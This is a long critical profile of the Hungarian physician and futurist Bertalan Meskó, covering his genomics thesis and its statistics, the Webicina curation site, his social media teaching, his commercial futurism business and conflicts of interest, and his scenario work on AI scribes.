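# Bertalan Meskó, the Medical Futurist: his career and his path to medical AI policy

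## Medical training and genomics research at the University of Debrecen

Bertalan Meskó is a Hungarian physician, author and paid speaker who works under the name The Medical Futurist. He holds a PhD in clinical genomics, directs The Medical Futurist Institute in Budapest, and writes about how digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI) may affect medicine.

Meskó studied medicine at the University of Debrecen, in eastern Hungary, from 2003 to 2009 and did his doctorate there from 2009 to 2012, according to the *Curriculum Vitae* filed with his thesis. He blogged as a student, and from 2008 he ran Webicina, a website that selected and organised online medical sources. *Meskó, Bertalan*, a profile by Hungary's national doctoral council (Országos Doktori Tanács), lists him as head of the institute from 2016 and gives his research field as medical futures studies. It dates his first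 paper on AI to 2017 and lists no papers from his genomics years.

### The thesis and its first two studies

Meskó defended his thesis, *Peripheral Blood Gene Expression Profiling as a Tool in Exploring the Pharmacogenomics*, on 19 November 2012. László Nagy, of Debrecen's department of biochemistry and molecular biology, supervised it. Pharmacogenomics is the study of how genes affect a patient's response to drugs. The thesis uses gene expression profiles, which measure how active many genes are in a sample, in this case white blood cells. Most earlier work on autoimmune diseases, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues, used biopsies of gut, skin or joint. Blood is far easier to take, but Meskó conceded that it reflects the diseased tissue only indirectly.

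The first study tested whether gene expression in blood can distinguish people with chronic inflammatory diseases from healthy people. Mesko, Poliska and colleagues (2010), in *Peripheral blood gene expression patterns discriminate among chronic inflammatory diseases and healthy controls*, compared 18 healthy people with 13 patients who had inflammatory bowel disease, 15 with psoriasis and 12 with rheumatoid arthritis. The team began with 400 genes that earlier research had linked to these diseases or to inflammation, and cut the list to 96. The expression of 53 of these genes differed between patients and healthy people in at least one disease. Five (ADM, AQP9, CXCL2, IL10 and NAMPT) differed in all three, and the team proposed them as universal markers of chronic inflammation.

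The team accepted any difference with a p-value below 0.05 and did not correct for running 96 tests at a time. At that threshold, about five genes in 96 will pass by chance. The main comparisons found many more, with 25 genes for bowel disease, 16 for psoriasis and 33 for arthritis. The comparisons within a disease look much less reliable. Only three genes differed between arthritis patients with bone erosion and those without, which is fewer than expected by chance, and those groups had four and eight people.

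The second study followed 13 arthritis patients on tocilizumab, an antibody that blocks the receptor for the inflammatory signal interleukin-6. In the Hungarian summary of the thesis, *A perifériás vér génexpressziós vizsgálata autoimmun betegségek farmakogenomikájában* (2012), Meskó reported 787 genes whose activity before treatment was associated with patients' response, though 13 patients is a very small sample for such a broad search. Removing genes that differ between the sexes left 686. Further filters left four, and a repeat measurement by another method confirmed three.

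### Predicting who will respond to infliximab

The third study is the most ambitious and the one with a clear clinical use. Infliximab is an antibody that blocks TNF-alpha, a protein that drives inflammation. Doctors give it for rheumatoid arthritis and Crohn's disease, a form of inflammatory bowel disease. It is expensive and often fails. *Peripheral blood derived gene panels predict response to infliximab* (Mesko, Poliska and colleagues, 2013) puts the share of non-responders at about 35% in Crohn's disease and 20% to 40% in arthritis.

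Doctors learn which patients respond by giving the drug and waiting. The study judged response at week 6 in Crohn's disease and at week 14 in arthritis. In patients who don't respond, the disease continues to do damage during that time, and a second drug of the same type may then work less well than it would have as the first choice. Symptom scores and routine laboratory values do not predict response well enough to help. A blood test that did so before the first infusion could spare some patients weeks of ineffective treatment and save their insurers the cost.

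The work had two stages, with different patients in each. In the first, the team analyzed blood from 20 Crohn's patients and 19 arthritis patients using microarrays, chips that measure the activity of 28,869 genes at once. Fourteen of the Crohn's patients and six of the arthritis patients responded to treatment. The team looked for genes whose activity differed significantly, and by at least 1.5-fold, between responders and non-responders. Before treatment, 48 genes met these criteria in Crohn's disease and 30 in arthritis. The final panels for the two diseases had no genes in common, although the team had expected them to share some because the diseases overlap in their biology.

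For the second stage, the team chose 91 genes from the microarray results and the literature and measured them with quantitative PCR, a more sensitive technique. The new group of patients consisted of 20 with Crohn's disease, 13 of whom responded, and 15 with arthritis, four of whom responded. According to a US patent application on the same work, Nagy, Mesko and colleagues' *Diagnostic method for predicting response to TNFalpha inhibitor* (2016), the team then excluded genes that showed no differences. That left 40 genes for Crohn's disease and 41 for arthritis, which the paper's *Supplementary Materials* list.

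Individually, these genes did poorly in the new patients. Four in each disease still differed significantly between responders and non-responders on a one-tailed test, but about two would have done so by chance.

So the team turned to panels, which are sets of genes read together, and used linear discriminant analysis (LDA) to separate responders from non-responders. LDA gives each gene a weight and adds the weighted activities into one score per patient. It chooses the weights that push the two groups' scores as far apart as possible relative to the spread within each group.

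A program searched for the panels:

1. It started with every gene in the pool and ran LDA.
2. It took one gene out and ran LDA again.
3. If accuracy fell, the gene went back in. If accuracy held, the gene stayed out for good.
4. It stopped when no remaining gene could go without a loss.

The order of removal affects which genes remain, and the team tried three rules for it. The first removed genes at random. The second also chose at random but was more likely to remove genes that separated the groups poorly on their own, and the third always removed the weakest gene.

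### Why thousands of perfect panels prove little

The thesis reports more than 9,500 panels per disease that separate responders from non-responders with 100% accuracy. Each panel had to do so in the first group of patients on the microarray data and in the second group on the PCR data. According to Nagy and colleagues, the figure comes from running each of the two random rules 5,000 times per disease. Nearly every run produced a perfect panel, with 4,747 and 4,909 for arthritis (9,656 in total) and 4,657 and 4,878 for Crohn's disease (9,535 in total). More runs would presumably have produced more panels, and the inventors put the total above 50,000.

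This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a few genes can often separate a few patients perfectly even when the genes have nothing to do with the drug. The calculation that follows was made for this report and appears in none of Meskó's papers.

Take 15 patients and five genes. There are 2^15, or 32,768, ways to label 15 people as responders or non-responders. Cover's function counting theorem (1965) gives the number of those labellings that a flat surface can separate, provided the points do not line up in some special way:

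$$2\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{14}{k} = 2\,(1+14+91+364+1001+2002) = 6946$$

That is 21% of them, so if someone had tossed a coin for each patient instead of giving the drug, a given set of five genes would have had about a one-in-five chance of separating heads from tails without error.

The search also had many possible panels to try. All 91 genes would form about 46.5 million five-gene panels, but the search used only the 41 arthritis genes, which form 749,398. Requiring a panel to separate both groups of patients is a strict test, because five genes can separate only 4.8% of the possible labellings of the 19 first-stage patients. Multiplying this share by the one for the other group gives about 1%, so some 7,600 five-gene panels would still pass by luck. The arthritis panels listed as best in the patent application have seven to nine genes, and the numbers rise steeply with panel size.

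| Genes in panel | Separable labellings, 19 patients | Separable labellings, 15 patients | Possible panels from 41 genes | Panels expected to separate both groups by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8% | 21% | 749,398 | about 7,600 |
| 6 | 12% | 40% | 4.5 million | about 210,000 |
| 7 | 24% | 60% | 22.5 million | about 3.3 million |
| 8 | 41% | 79% | 95.5 million | about 31 million |

These figures are rough. LDA does not always find a separating surface where one exists, and the program removed redundant genes, so the last column is not directly comparable with the 9,500. On the other hand, the split between four responders and eleven non-responders was uneven, which usually makes separation easier, and the team had already filtered the genes for differences.

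The program's starting point matters even more than the number of panels. With 41 genes and at most 19 patients, or 40 genes and 20 Crohn's patients, a flat surface can separate the patients perfectly however they are labelled. The program could therefore start from perfect separation whatever the drug did, and it never accepted a loss of accuracy as it removed genes. Some of the panels may well contain real information about infliximab, but the number of panels is not evidence that they do.

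Meskó knew that a study of this kind can produce many strong gene lists. In his Hungarian summary, he notes that earlier work by Domany had pointed to this, and he treats the result as a clinical demonstration of it.

### Cross-validation after the genes had been chosen

Cross-validation is meant to detect this kind of luck. The leave-one-out version fits LDA to all patients but one, predicts that patient's response, and repeats this for every patient. For the three arthritis panels it rates best, the patent application reports 95% to 100% correct predictions in the first group of patients and 87% to 93% in the second. For Crohn's disease, the figures are 90% to 95% and 80% to 85%.

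In the second arthritis group, the gene-based predictions were right for 13 of 15 patients (87%). Eleven of the 15 were non-responders, so predicting failure for everybody, without looking at the genes, would have been right for 11. In the second Crohn's group, the gene-based predictions were right for 16 of 20 patients (80%), and predicting success for everybody would have been right for 13.

Even this small margin is probably too large. Mesko and colleagues used all the patients to find panels with perfect separation and then cross-validated those panels, so each patient held out for testing had already helped to choose the genes. *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes*, a paper on microarray signatures, describes choosing genes from the entire dataset before cross-validation as the most severe form of selection bias. *A scale space approach for unsupervised feature selection in mass spectra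 classification* cites an experiment in which this bias produced perfect classification of fake data. Repeating the whole gene search each time a patient is left out avoids the bias. The team also picked its best panels partly for their cross-validation scores, which inflates those scores further.

The negative control, a list of the genes with the highest p-values, separated only 53% to 55% of patients. This was a weak check because the team had picked those genes for showing no difference. Shuffling the response labels at random and rerunning the full search would have been a much harder test.

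The choice of best genes also varied between the patent application and the 2013 paper. The gene GZMB is in two of the three arthritis panels rated highest in the patent application. The 2013 paper ranks genes by how often they appear in panels with cross-validation accuracy above 80%, and GZMB appears in none of those panels.

The paper's conclusion, that the panels "can also be validated in independent cohorts", is stronger than these data allow. In the discussion section, the team is more careful, acknowledging how small the groups were and saying that no ultimate panel exists, only a pool of promising genes for other researchers to test in larger cohorts. Meskó's summary likewise names the 24 strongest genes as worth validating in bigger international groups. The patent application gives a minimum of 120 to 140 samples for proper statistics, while the study had 40 Crohn's patients and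 34 arthritis patients in all.

### What became of the panels

No published study appears to have tested any of the 2013 panels unchanged in a new, larger group of patients. *Uncovering Novel Pre-Treatment Molecular Biomarkers for Anti-TNF Therapeutic Response in Patients with Crohn's Disease* (2022) reused the microarray results from the first 20 Crohn's patients, but it examined its own candidate genes.

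The closest thing to a successor came from industry. The Hungarian drug company Egis holds the patent application, first filed in Hungary a month before Meskó's defence, and launched its own version of infliximab in the region in 2013. The 2013 paper's competing-interests statement lists co-author Zsolt Holló's employment at Egis but not the patent application. Holló and another co-author, Gábor Zahuczky, later helped to develop the PREDYSTIC Infliximab RA Kit, a commercial blood test for arthritis patients. Egis (2021) announced that the kit had received its European CE certificate in December 2020.

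The makers of that test chose its genes afresh, so it does not validate the earlier panels. In *A Prospective, Multicenter, Clinical Performance Evaluation Study*, Sebeszta, Tauberne Jakab and colleagues (2020) enrolled 220 arthritis patients and used RNA sequencing to identify 250 candidate genes, of which 44 differed significantly between non-responders and good responders. Meskó was not a co-author. *Genes predictive on the efficacy of infliximab in the treatment of rheumatoid arthritis*, by Tauberné Jakab, Holló and colleagues (2020), gives interim results for three models that were 99% to 100% accurate on the data used to build them and 84% to 88% accurate on verification. Holló later reported that validation studies had confirmed the 44-gene set.

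Unvalidated panels were normal in this field at the time. Burska, Roget and colleagues (2014), in *Gene expression analysis in RA*, reviewed other teams' blood tests for predicting infliximab response, including two eight-gene signatures with high reported accuracy, and found that both still lacked independent validation. Larger studies in Crohn's disease have been discouraging. *Baseline Expression of Immune Gene Modules in Blood is Associated With Primary Response to Anti-TNF Therapy in Crohn's Disease Patients* (2023) found links between blood gene activity and response, but the researchers could not build a clinically useful predictive model from them. A systematic review from July 2026, *Current and novel biomarkers for predicting and assessing therapeutic response in inflammatory bowel disease*, still describes the fact that some patients never respond to anti-TNF drugs as a major challenge.

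## Webicina and teaching doctors to use social media

Meskó had a large online audience well before he earned his doctorate. In 2006, while a medical student at Debrecen, he started Scienceroll, a blog about genetics and medicine. It soon turned to Web 2.0, then the name for blogs, wikis, social networks and other sites whose users write the content. In an interview from about 2010, he told the website Highlight HEALTH that he started the blog as an experiment in sharing the resources he used in his studies.

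### Scienceroll, Medgadget and Wikipedia

After five years of blogging, Meskó counted 2,427 posts (about four every three days), 10,699 comments and more than 2.2 million visitors, according to *Medicinsk Museion's ScienceRoll 5 years today*, a post from Copenhagen's medical museum. He also ran two blog carnivals, regular round-ups of posts on one subject that move from host to host. One covered genetics and the other "Medicine 2.0". The pathologist Keith Kaplan (2008), in *Medicine 2.0*, offered to host the second when it was about to reach its 22nd edition. Meskó later moved both to the site FriendFeed, where few other people contributed, and he admitted that they had become more of a repository than a collaboration.

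Scienceroll's main awards came from Medgadget, a medical technology blog that Meskó co-edited in 2007 and 2008. His CV lists Medgadget's prize for best medical technologies and informatics blog for every year from 2007 to 2010, but other accounts support only three wins. For 2007, Medicinsk Museion's *biomedicine on display chosen as a finalist in the medical blog awards* names Scienceroll as one of five finalists. In *Video message to students learning "Medicine 2.0"*, Dave deBronkart (2010), an American cancer survivor who campaigns for patients as e-Patient Dave, described the February 2010 win as the second in a row. Meskó called the next one the third in his own review of 2011, reposted by Better Health.

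Meskó had more than 6,000 Twitter followers in April 2011, according to Global Voices, and 19,000 by late 2012. When he had a question about medicine or his PhD, he asked them all at once because he could not know in advance who had the answer, and he said that a valid reply generally came within minutes. Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, recalls in *Meet and learn from Dr Twitter* (2012) that the *New York Times* had described Meskó using Twitter to diagnose a 16-year-old with repeated acute pancreatitis. Smith adds Meskó's caution that such a request works only for someone who has already built a knowledgeable following.

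Meskó also worked publicly on Wikipedia. Kaplan mentions that he maintained its medicine portals, and he belonged to WikiProject Medicine, whose volunteers coordinate the medical articles in the English edition. He was 18th of 19 authors on *Wikipedia* (Heilman, Kemmann and colleagues, 2011), a paper by members of the group which argued that doctors should edit the encyclopedia because patients and doctors were already reading it. Its medical articles drew about 150 million page views a month, and one study had found that 70% of junior physicians used it in a given week. The studies reviewed in the paper found few factual errors but many omissions. More than 80% of the 20,000 medical articles were still at the earliest stages of development, and only about 160 had earned one of Wikipedia's two quality labels.

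### How Webicina chose its sources

Meskó founded Webicina in 2008, before he graduated. He saw a growing number of empowered patients, or e-patients, who used information and technology to take an active part in their own care. He thought most of their doctors were neither able nor willing to follow them online. Smith reports that Meskó called this a "horrible gap" and considered closing it his mission. An early profile, Trend Hunter's *Web-Savvy Doctors*, quotes him describing Webicina as a bridge between the two groups.

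Meskó also had a practical reason for creating Webicina. The Health On the Net Foundation, a Swiss non-profit, already certified medical websites under its HONcode, but he found that such services did not cover social media. Webicina was meant to do so, with free pages on particular diseases for patients and on medical specialties for professionals. According to a 2010 post on the blog Eye on FDA, the diabetes page linked to news, blogs, podcasts, patient forums, Twitter feeds, videos, mobile apps and sites in the virtual world Second Life.

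Smith describes Meskó's curation, the selecting and organising of these sources, as a routine of three steps:

1. Meskó asked his network each day what was important.
2. His team prepared and refined what came back.
3. He checked the result himself.

Meskó told Claire Pillar (2013) of the journal *HealthManagement* that he began a new collection by asking medical networks whose members he knew for their favourite sources on the topic. His team then built the collection by following what he called his "300-step algorithm", and he reviewed every source again. Communities of doctors and e-patients checked the collection before publication. The algorithm seems to have been a checklist for people rather than software, since he had earlier told Highlight HEALTH that his team had to perform a very long list of steps. He also told Highlight HEALTH that each page listed the quality features behind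 the decision to include a source.

Webicina grew more slowly than Meskó had planned. In about 2010 it had 65 topics in 15 languages and about 2,000 sources, and he expected it to pass 100 topics and reach 20 languages that December. He told Rebecca Aris in *Medicine 2.0*, an undated interview from his PhD years, that it had over 80 topics and 3,200 sources in 17 languages. Smith gives 80 topics and 17 languages in October 2012. The CV filed with his thesis, from about the same time, lists over 100 topics and 18 languages. All these figures probably came from Meskó.

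It is unclear who paid for the site. Users paid nothing, and Meskó said he would also build special versions for American hospitals for free. He ran the site through a company, Webicina LLC, and also advised drug and medical technology firms, but he did not explain in any of these interviews how the site covered its costs. The funding matters somewhat because he was also telling Aris that drug companies should do more to reach doctors through social media. There is no sign that his clients influenced the selection. The only outside award on record is a second prize, for projects already under way, in a social innovation tournament that the EIB Institute, part of the European Investment Bank group, held in November 2012.

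The EIB Institute later listed the project as *THE MEDICAL FUTURIST (former WEBICINA)*. Webicina seems to have been absorbed into Meskó's next venture, though it is not clear when he stopped updating the collections.

### The course and its badges

Webicina gave doctors a list of sources. Meskó also taught medical students how to use such sources, in an elective course he launched at Debrecen in 2008 and later took to Semmelweis University in Budapest. In *Digital Literacy in the Medical Curriculum*, Mesko (2015) describes ten 90-minute lectures on subjects such as search engines, medical blogging, Wikipedia, smartphone apps and e-patients. The paper dates the move to 2012 but also reports on Semmelweis students from 2010/2011 onwards, so he must have taught there before 2012.

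He tried to reach the students where they already spent their time, with one to three questions a day on the course's Facebook page. The first correct answers won bonus points, and the student with the most points did not have to take the written exam. In April 2012 he put an extended version of the course online as The Social MEDia Course. It had 16 presentations, each with handouts and a test. Students who passed a test earned a badge they could share on social media, and those who passed all 16 earned the title of "Ultimate Expert".

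Anyone could take the online course for free. Smith describes a British doctor who had planned to fly to Hungary every week for the lectures until Meskó put them on the web. By October 2012, about a thousand people had taken part of the course, but only five had passed every test. The tests were hard, and Meskó had failed some himself. The Semmelweis students had more reason to finish, because completing the online course could exempt them from the written exam.

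In the 2015 paper, 932 of these students answered surveys before and after the course. The share who did not know how to define social media fell from 46.7% to 8.8%, and the share who could define it perfectly rose from 5.8% to 23.2%. Almost all (99.7%) liked the course, although about a fifth never visited its website. These results show that the students enjoyed the course and learned its vocabulary, but they are weak evidence that it made anyone a better doctor. The students had chosen the course, there was no comparison group, much of the survey relied on self-reports, and the study did not measure long-term effects. Meskó was also evaluating his own teaching, and the paper declares no conflicts of interest although his company's website hosted the online version of the course.

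In his CV, Meskó describes this as the world's first university course on social media and medicine, and Webicina as the "first and only" service of its kind. Interviewers and his publisher repeated both claims, but none offers evidence beyond his own statements. The 2015 paper contains a more careful claim, that the course is the only one of its type "to the best of our knowledge".

### The handbook

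In 2013 Springer published the course material as a book, *Social Media in Clinical Practice* (Meskó, 2013). Meskó set out to give doctors practical skills that would outlast particular websites, a sensible aim because two of the networks he covers, Google+ and FriendFeed, have since closed. The book has 17 short chapters in 155 pages, and the advice is very basic in places. One chapter explains how to search Google for PDF files about diabetes, and another how to register a blog. Chapters end with a self-test and a list of things to try.

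Guido Giunti (2013), in *"Social Media in Clinical Practice" Book Review*, found most of the book introductory and thought its use of statistics and case studies was its strongest point. The statistics are useful, but the case studies need more caution because all six stories in the chapter on e-patients are encouraging. In one, a Dutch patient found an American oncologist through a comment on his blog and was later free of cancer. Nobody in the chapter is harmed by following bad advice, but the Wikipedia paper that Meskó had co-signed cites a survey in which about 3% of people who used online health information said it had seriously harmed them or someone they knew.

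### Whether curation was quality control

The main doubt about Webicina is whether a selection made by one man and his online contacts deserved people's trust. Some readers treated it as quality control. In MSK Library's *Resource Highlights*, for example, librarians at a cancer centre recommended it as a way to tell fact from fiction on social media.

Meskó encouraged this in his handbook, where he tells doctors that certifications make it easier to judge a website and gives HONcode and Webicina as examples. He doesn't mention at that point that Webicina is his own company, though the title page lists it as his affiliation. In a sample conversation later in the book, a doctor asks whether a website the patient found through Google carried the logo of HONcode, Webicina or a bloggers' code of ethics. It did not, so the doctor replies that the patient "cannot be sure that website is medically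 reliable". But Webicina listed only a few thousand sources, so the absence of its logo would usually have meant that nobody there had looked at the site.

The book's criteria have a similar weakness. They cover whether a site names its authors, cites references and has a privacy policy and a medical disclaimer. They are reasonable, but a site can meet them all and still give bad advice. Meskó was also inconsistent about popularity. In the caption to his example of a good website, he says that its references and more than 1,500 subscribers "ensure high quality", but in a later chapter he says that popularity does not determine a blog's quality.

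Meskó's own review of every source can't have been much use in some languages. Webicina had pages in Japanese and Chinese, but his CV lists only Hungarian, English and French. He must have relied on other people's judgement for those pages, and none of the interviews covers how he chose these people.

Meskó, however, told Pillar that the final check by doctors and e-patients ensured that only the very best sources got in. He also relied on users to report problems after publication, such as a change in how a site advertised, and said in about 2010 that they had asked him to remove only one source out of 2,000, a blog about autism. That figure is somewhat reassuring, but it measures complaints rather than accuracy, and people who trust a list have little reason to complain about it. A better test would have been to have specialists judge a sample of chosen and rejected sources without knowing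 which were which. No such test appears to have been published.

In the Wikipedia paper, Heilman and colleagues raised a different objection. They considered the "Internet prescription", in which doctors direct patients to good websites, and noted randomized trials showing that patients then use those sites more. They still thought the better question was how to improve what everyone already reads. Webicina was a large-scale Internet prescription, and Meskó put his name to both approaches within three years. The two can coexist, and as 18th author he may have had little say in the paper's wording.

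### Patients as equal partners

By about 2010, Meskó was already convinced that patients should be partners in their care. He told Highlight HEALTH that medical schools trained doctors to guide patients without asking their real opinion. He expected more and more patients to become equal partners in treatment, "which is the real goal after all". Some doctors he knew feared this because they did not know what they would do when a patient had read about a new treatment before they had.

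The handbook distinguishes e-patients, who use the internet strategically, from "Googlers", who find a lot of information and become frustrated because they cannot sort it. Doctors are supposed to turn Googlers into e-patients with a few well-chosen questions, and to act as "gatekeepers" and "sentries" of online information. So the patient becomes an equal, but largely by learning to use sources that professionals have approved. DeBronkart, whom Meskó quotes in the same chapter, goes further and wants treatment goals to come out of discussion between patient and clinician. He says that when he sets the goal himself, reaching it is an achievement and not a matter of behaving well.

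Meskó let his students hear this from patients directly. In 2010 he asked e-patients to record two-minute videos for the class, and deBronkart sent one. Three years later deBronkart lectured to the course in person, which he recounts in *New speech at @Berci's Healthcare Social Media course in Budapest* (e-Patient Dave, 2013). In that post he praises Meskó as a "visionary young doctor" but also discloses that he was by then an unpaid adviser to Webicina. The two later worked together on patient design, their term for including patients in the highest-level decisions about health care.

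## The Medical Futurist as website, institute, books and lectures

Meskó left genomics after his PhD. In 2013 he said he was working on becoming a medical futurist. That year he attended FutureMed, Singularity University's course on technology and medicine, according to me.sh's *Bertalan Meskó*, a third-party profile. By February 2014 CNN was calling him a medical futurist in its introduction to *10 ways mobile technology will save your life in the future*, an article he wrote for its website.

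He later explained the change in *A 100-Year-Old Martian In An Exoskeleton*, an interview with his own editorial team at The Medical Futurist. He said genetic research left him no chance to follow AI, robotics or sensors, and that a discovery might take 5 to 15 years to reach patients. He felt the world would change faster than that, and decided to follow many fields instead of studying one in depth.

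In the same interview he says his group had a patent on a result that would later become a test for choosing cancer treatments. But the patent application from his doctoral work was about infliximab, which is not a cancer drug.

### Books, courses and keynotes

The Medical Futurist is mainly a website with a weekly newsletter, and most of the rest of the business depends on the site's audience. The Medical Futurist claims more than 5 million readers and over 300,000 LinkedIn followers. Meskó also sells e-books and online courses and gives paid keynote lectures.

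His first general book, *The Guide to the Future of Medicine*, came out in 2014. Its main warning, in the excerpts he published as *What will future of medicine look like?* (2014), is that new technology will "wash away the medical system we know" if it arrives before medicine has prepared, leaving a service run by technology, without personal contact. He wanted doctors and patients to redesign health care deliberately before that happened. The Next Web's *11 tech innovations changing medicine* (2015) and a second article a week later divided the book's trends into those already under way and those at an earlier stage, which included medical decisions made with AI.

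A second book, *My Health: Upgraded*, followed, and in 2025 he published one in Hungarian, *Térkép a jövőhöz* (Map to the Future). His biographies call him an "Amazon Top 100 author". The University of Debrecen's *The place of futures studies in scientific decision-making* (2026) traces this to the 2014 book, which it says reached Amazon's global top 100, without saying how long it stayed there.

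The newer titles are mostly short e-books. The self-publishing site Leanpub sells 13 of them in a bundle, *All The Books of The Medical Futurist*, for at least $129, compared with $289.07 if bought separately. Four have AI in the title, including *Generative AI in Healthcare* and *100 Questions and Answers about AI in Healthcare*. Others are for investors, drug companies and policymakers.

Meskó's lectures are harder to count, and nobody else seems to have checked his totals. By his own figures he had given over 300 by 2012. The author note for the 2014 book at Barnes & Noble gives more than 500, and a 2021 speaker page, EIT Health's *Bertalan Mesko*, still had "500+". The total had passed 900 by 2024, and his own biography still gave that figure in November 2026, so he evidently updates it only now and then. The earlier totals were of "presentations", which included university courses, and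 the later ones are of "keynotes". Going from 500 to 900 in ten years would mean about 40 lectures a year, which is plausible for a professional speaker.

### A small institute

The Medical Futurist Institute is the research side of the business. Its stated aim on one page is to start public discussion about the move from paternalistic medicine to an equal partnership between patients and professionals. On another, it is to publish peer-reviewed papers on medical futures studies, which applies established foresight methods to questions about medicine.

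The second page lists a research team of four: Meskó, the digital health researcher Pranavsingh Dhunnoo, the physician Gellért Katonai and the psychologist Nóra Árvai. Dhunnoo is also affiliated with Atlantic Technological University in Ireland, and the other three with a doctoral school at the University of Debrecen. So the institute looks more like a small research group around Meskó than a freestanding research centre. It has still produced widely cited work, especially its papers on AI devices and their regulation.

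Neither page lists a funder for this research. The lectures, books and courses are the likely source of money, but no public accounts appear to separate the institute's budget from Meskó's commercial income.

### The Semmelweis title

Many of Meskó's biographies call him a private professor at Semmelweis University, Hungary's best-known medical school. This is a translation of *egyetemi magántanár*, a title that Hungarian universities give to outside experts who teach for them. It is not a salaried chair, and English-speaking readers may easily overestimate it. The register of the National Doctoral Council (Országos Doktori Tanács) lists the institute as his only workplace, which is consistent with his not holding a salaried post at the university.

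At Semmelweis, he was linked to the Department of Behavioural Sciences, where Zsuzsa Győrffy worked. She co-wrote three of his papers between 2017 and 2019. He taught his social media course at the university, and he and Győrffy studied how digital health changes the roles of doctors and patients.

Meskó has probably stopped working at Semmelweis, though he may still hold the title of Private Professor. The Medical Futurist's own biography of him, *Dr. Bertalan Meskó*, said in November 2026 that he "serves as a Private Professor" there. The me.sh profile, from mid-2026, calls him a former one, but it is weak evidence because it also repeats the old figure of 500 keynotes. His papers from 2024 and 2025 are better evidence that he has left, since they list his affiliations as the institute and Debrecen. The University of Debrecen's long account of his career, from August 2026, also does not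 mention Semmelweis.

He currently teaches at Debrecen as a contract instructor in the Department of Operative Techniques and Surgical Research. He offers two online courses, one on digital health and one on AI in medicine. The dean of medicine wants him to take a leading role in a planned committee on AI.

### Paid by the industry he assesses

Meskó has a conflict of interest because he works for companies that gain or lose from the technologies he assesses, and he advertises this work. The Medical Futurist describes him as a keynote speaker for "pharma and insurance companies, banks, and governments", and his biography says that he has spoken for the world's ten largest drug companies. pharmaphorum's *medical futurist Bertalan Meskó* also describes him as a consultant to drug and medical technology firms. Some of these companies may also buy his e-books on investing in digital health and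 on the future of the drug industry.

He replies that he accepts no sponsorship for his yearly list of 100 companies. The rule is useful, because a paid place would be worthless to readers, but it covers only the list. A company can still pay him for a lecture, and he does not seem to publish a list of clients or fees that readers could compare with his recommendations.

There is no evidence that a client has changed what Meskó wrote, but a more general influence is more likely. Companies rarely hire a futurist to say that little will change, so a speaker who depends on their invitations has a reason to expect large changes and to treat slow adoption as a problem. This does not make him wrong, but it is a reason to examine his methods and record.

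### How medical futures studies works

Futures studies has been an academic field since the 1960s. Meskó wants medicine to adopt its methods because, he argues, discussions of medicine's future have too often relied on the opinions of prominent experts. His own early work largely did the same. *A Practical Guide to Using Futures Methods in Health Care* (Mesko, Kristóf and colleagues, 2025) explains the main methods with examples from other researchers.

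Horizon scanning is a systematic search of research papers, databases and expert opinion for early signs of change. One group used it to assess whether existing regulations were adequate for medical products based on nanotechnology.

To make a futures wheel, participants write an event in the middle of a sheet of paper and its direct consequences around it. They then ignore the original event and ask what each consequence would lead to, repeating this step as they work outwards. An Iranian team used this method to identify 81 effects of pandemics on older people.

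In scenario analysis, a team chooses a driving force and a major uncertainty and combines them into several possible futures, usually four. Researchers in Eindhoven used it to explore how people with mental illness might live in future. Their two uncertainties were how much money there would be and how well these people could integrate socially. Community care with strong social support was the preferred option whether money was short or not. The method is good for finding options like this, which people can choose without having to guess the budget.

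Backcasting begins with a future that people want and works back to the steps needed to reach it. A study of global health preparedness started from a resilient world in 2030 and produced 13 plans.

Meskó and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test a scenario in the present, that groups tend to agree with one another, and that a vivid scenario can turn into an expectation. They also suspect that most practitioners choose a method by personal preference. They argue that foresight should improve today's decisions rather than predict events. It should then be judged by whether decisions improve, but the examples mostly show that teams used a method and drew conclusions from it, not that anyone made better decisions as a result.

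### Four futures for AI scribes

In *Four Scenarios of AI Scribe Adoption in Healthcare* (2026), Meskó himself applied scenario analysis to AI scribes, apps that listen to a consultation and write the medical record. He treated growing evidence from studies as the driving force and acceptance by medical professionals as the uncertainty.

| | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **High acceptance** | *Dangerous Hype*: doctors adopt scribes because of hope and sales claims | *The End of Administration*: scribes become routine, and work without them is unimaginable |
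| **Low acceptance** | *Forever Promise*: scribes remain a niche tool, for good reason | *Human Obstacle*: scribes work, but doctors resist them over trust, liability and consent |

Meskó concludes that without growing evidence there is nothing to discuss. He believes the evidence is growing, so he sees acceptance as the remaining problem. He expects "a long decade of adoption struggles" unless someone wins doctors over.

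The grid is clear, but the conclusion depends on where medicine now stands in it, and Meskó gives his answer to that only in a parenthesis. The best figures he gives elsewhere are modest. The Medical Futurist's *5 Reasons Physicians Should Get On Board With AI Scribes* cites a study of five US academic health systems in which scribes were associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time, or about 3% of those hours. Durham University's announcement of a *Lancet* article urging caution describes the evidence on efficiency and accuracy as mixed.

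Acceptance does not look especially low. According to the University of Edinburgh, 40% of British general practitioners say they have used such tools. Doctors who have tried a scribe don't necessarily trust it, but the combination of mixed evidence and rapid uptake looks more like *Dangerous Hype* than *Human Obstacle*. If so, better studies would be the priority, and a campaign to persuade doctors could make matters worse.

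The axes are also a problem. Meskó writes "no evidence, no adoption" under *Forever Promise*, yet *Dangerous Hype* describes adoption without evidence. There is also no box for strong evidence of harm. The Edinburgh researchers reviewed 27 articles and warned that scribes may record a patient's words and still miss the patient's experience, which counting the minutes saved would not detect. The Eindhoven team tested its scenarios with documents, interviews and a workshop. Meskó's article mentions no such step, and a few sceptical doctors might have caught these problems.

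### Building a field

The case for medical futures studies as a separate field rests largely on a 2024 review by Meskó, Kristóf and colleagues, *Exploring the Need for Medical Futures Studies*. They found 59 studies that had used futures methods in health care, 19 of them on national strategies. They counted eight methods in use out of more than 50 available and took this as a sign that medicine was neglecting the rest.

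That count is unreliable. To be included, a study had to use a recognised futures method. The criteria gave seven examples, and all seven are among the eight methods the team found. The review's own table also contains methods outside the eight. Cross-impact analysis, which examines how possible events would affect one another's likelihood, appears in three of the Iranian and American studies alone. In searching one database, the team also examined only the first 100 of 1,301 records, as ranked by Google Scholar. The review does show that researchers had been using these methods in health care for decades, but not how many methods they had left unused.

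Meskó and colleagues recommended a specialised journal, adding futures methods to the medical curriculum and appointing futurists to help with national strategy. These recommendations would benefit a professional futurist, though they may still be good advice.

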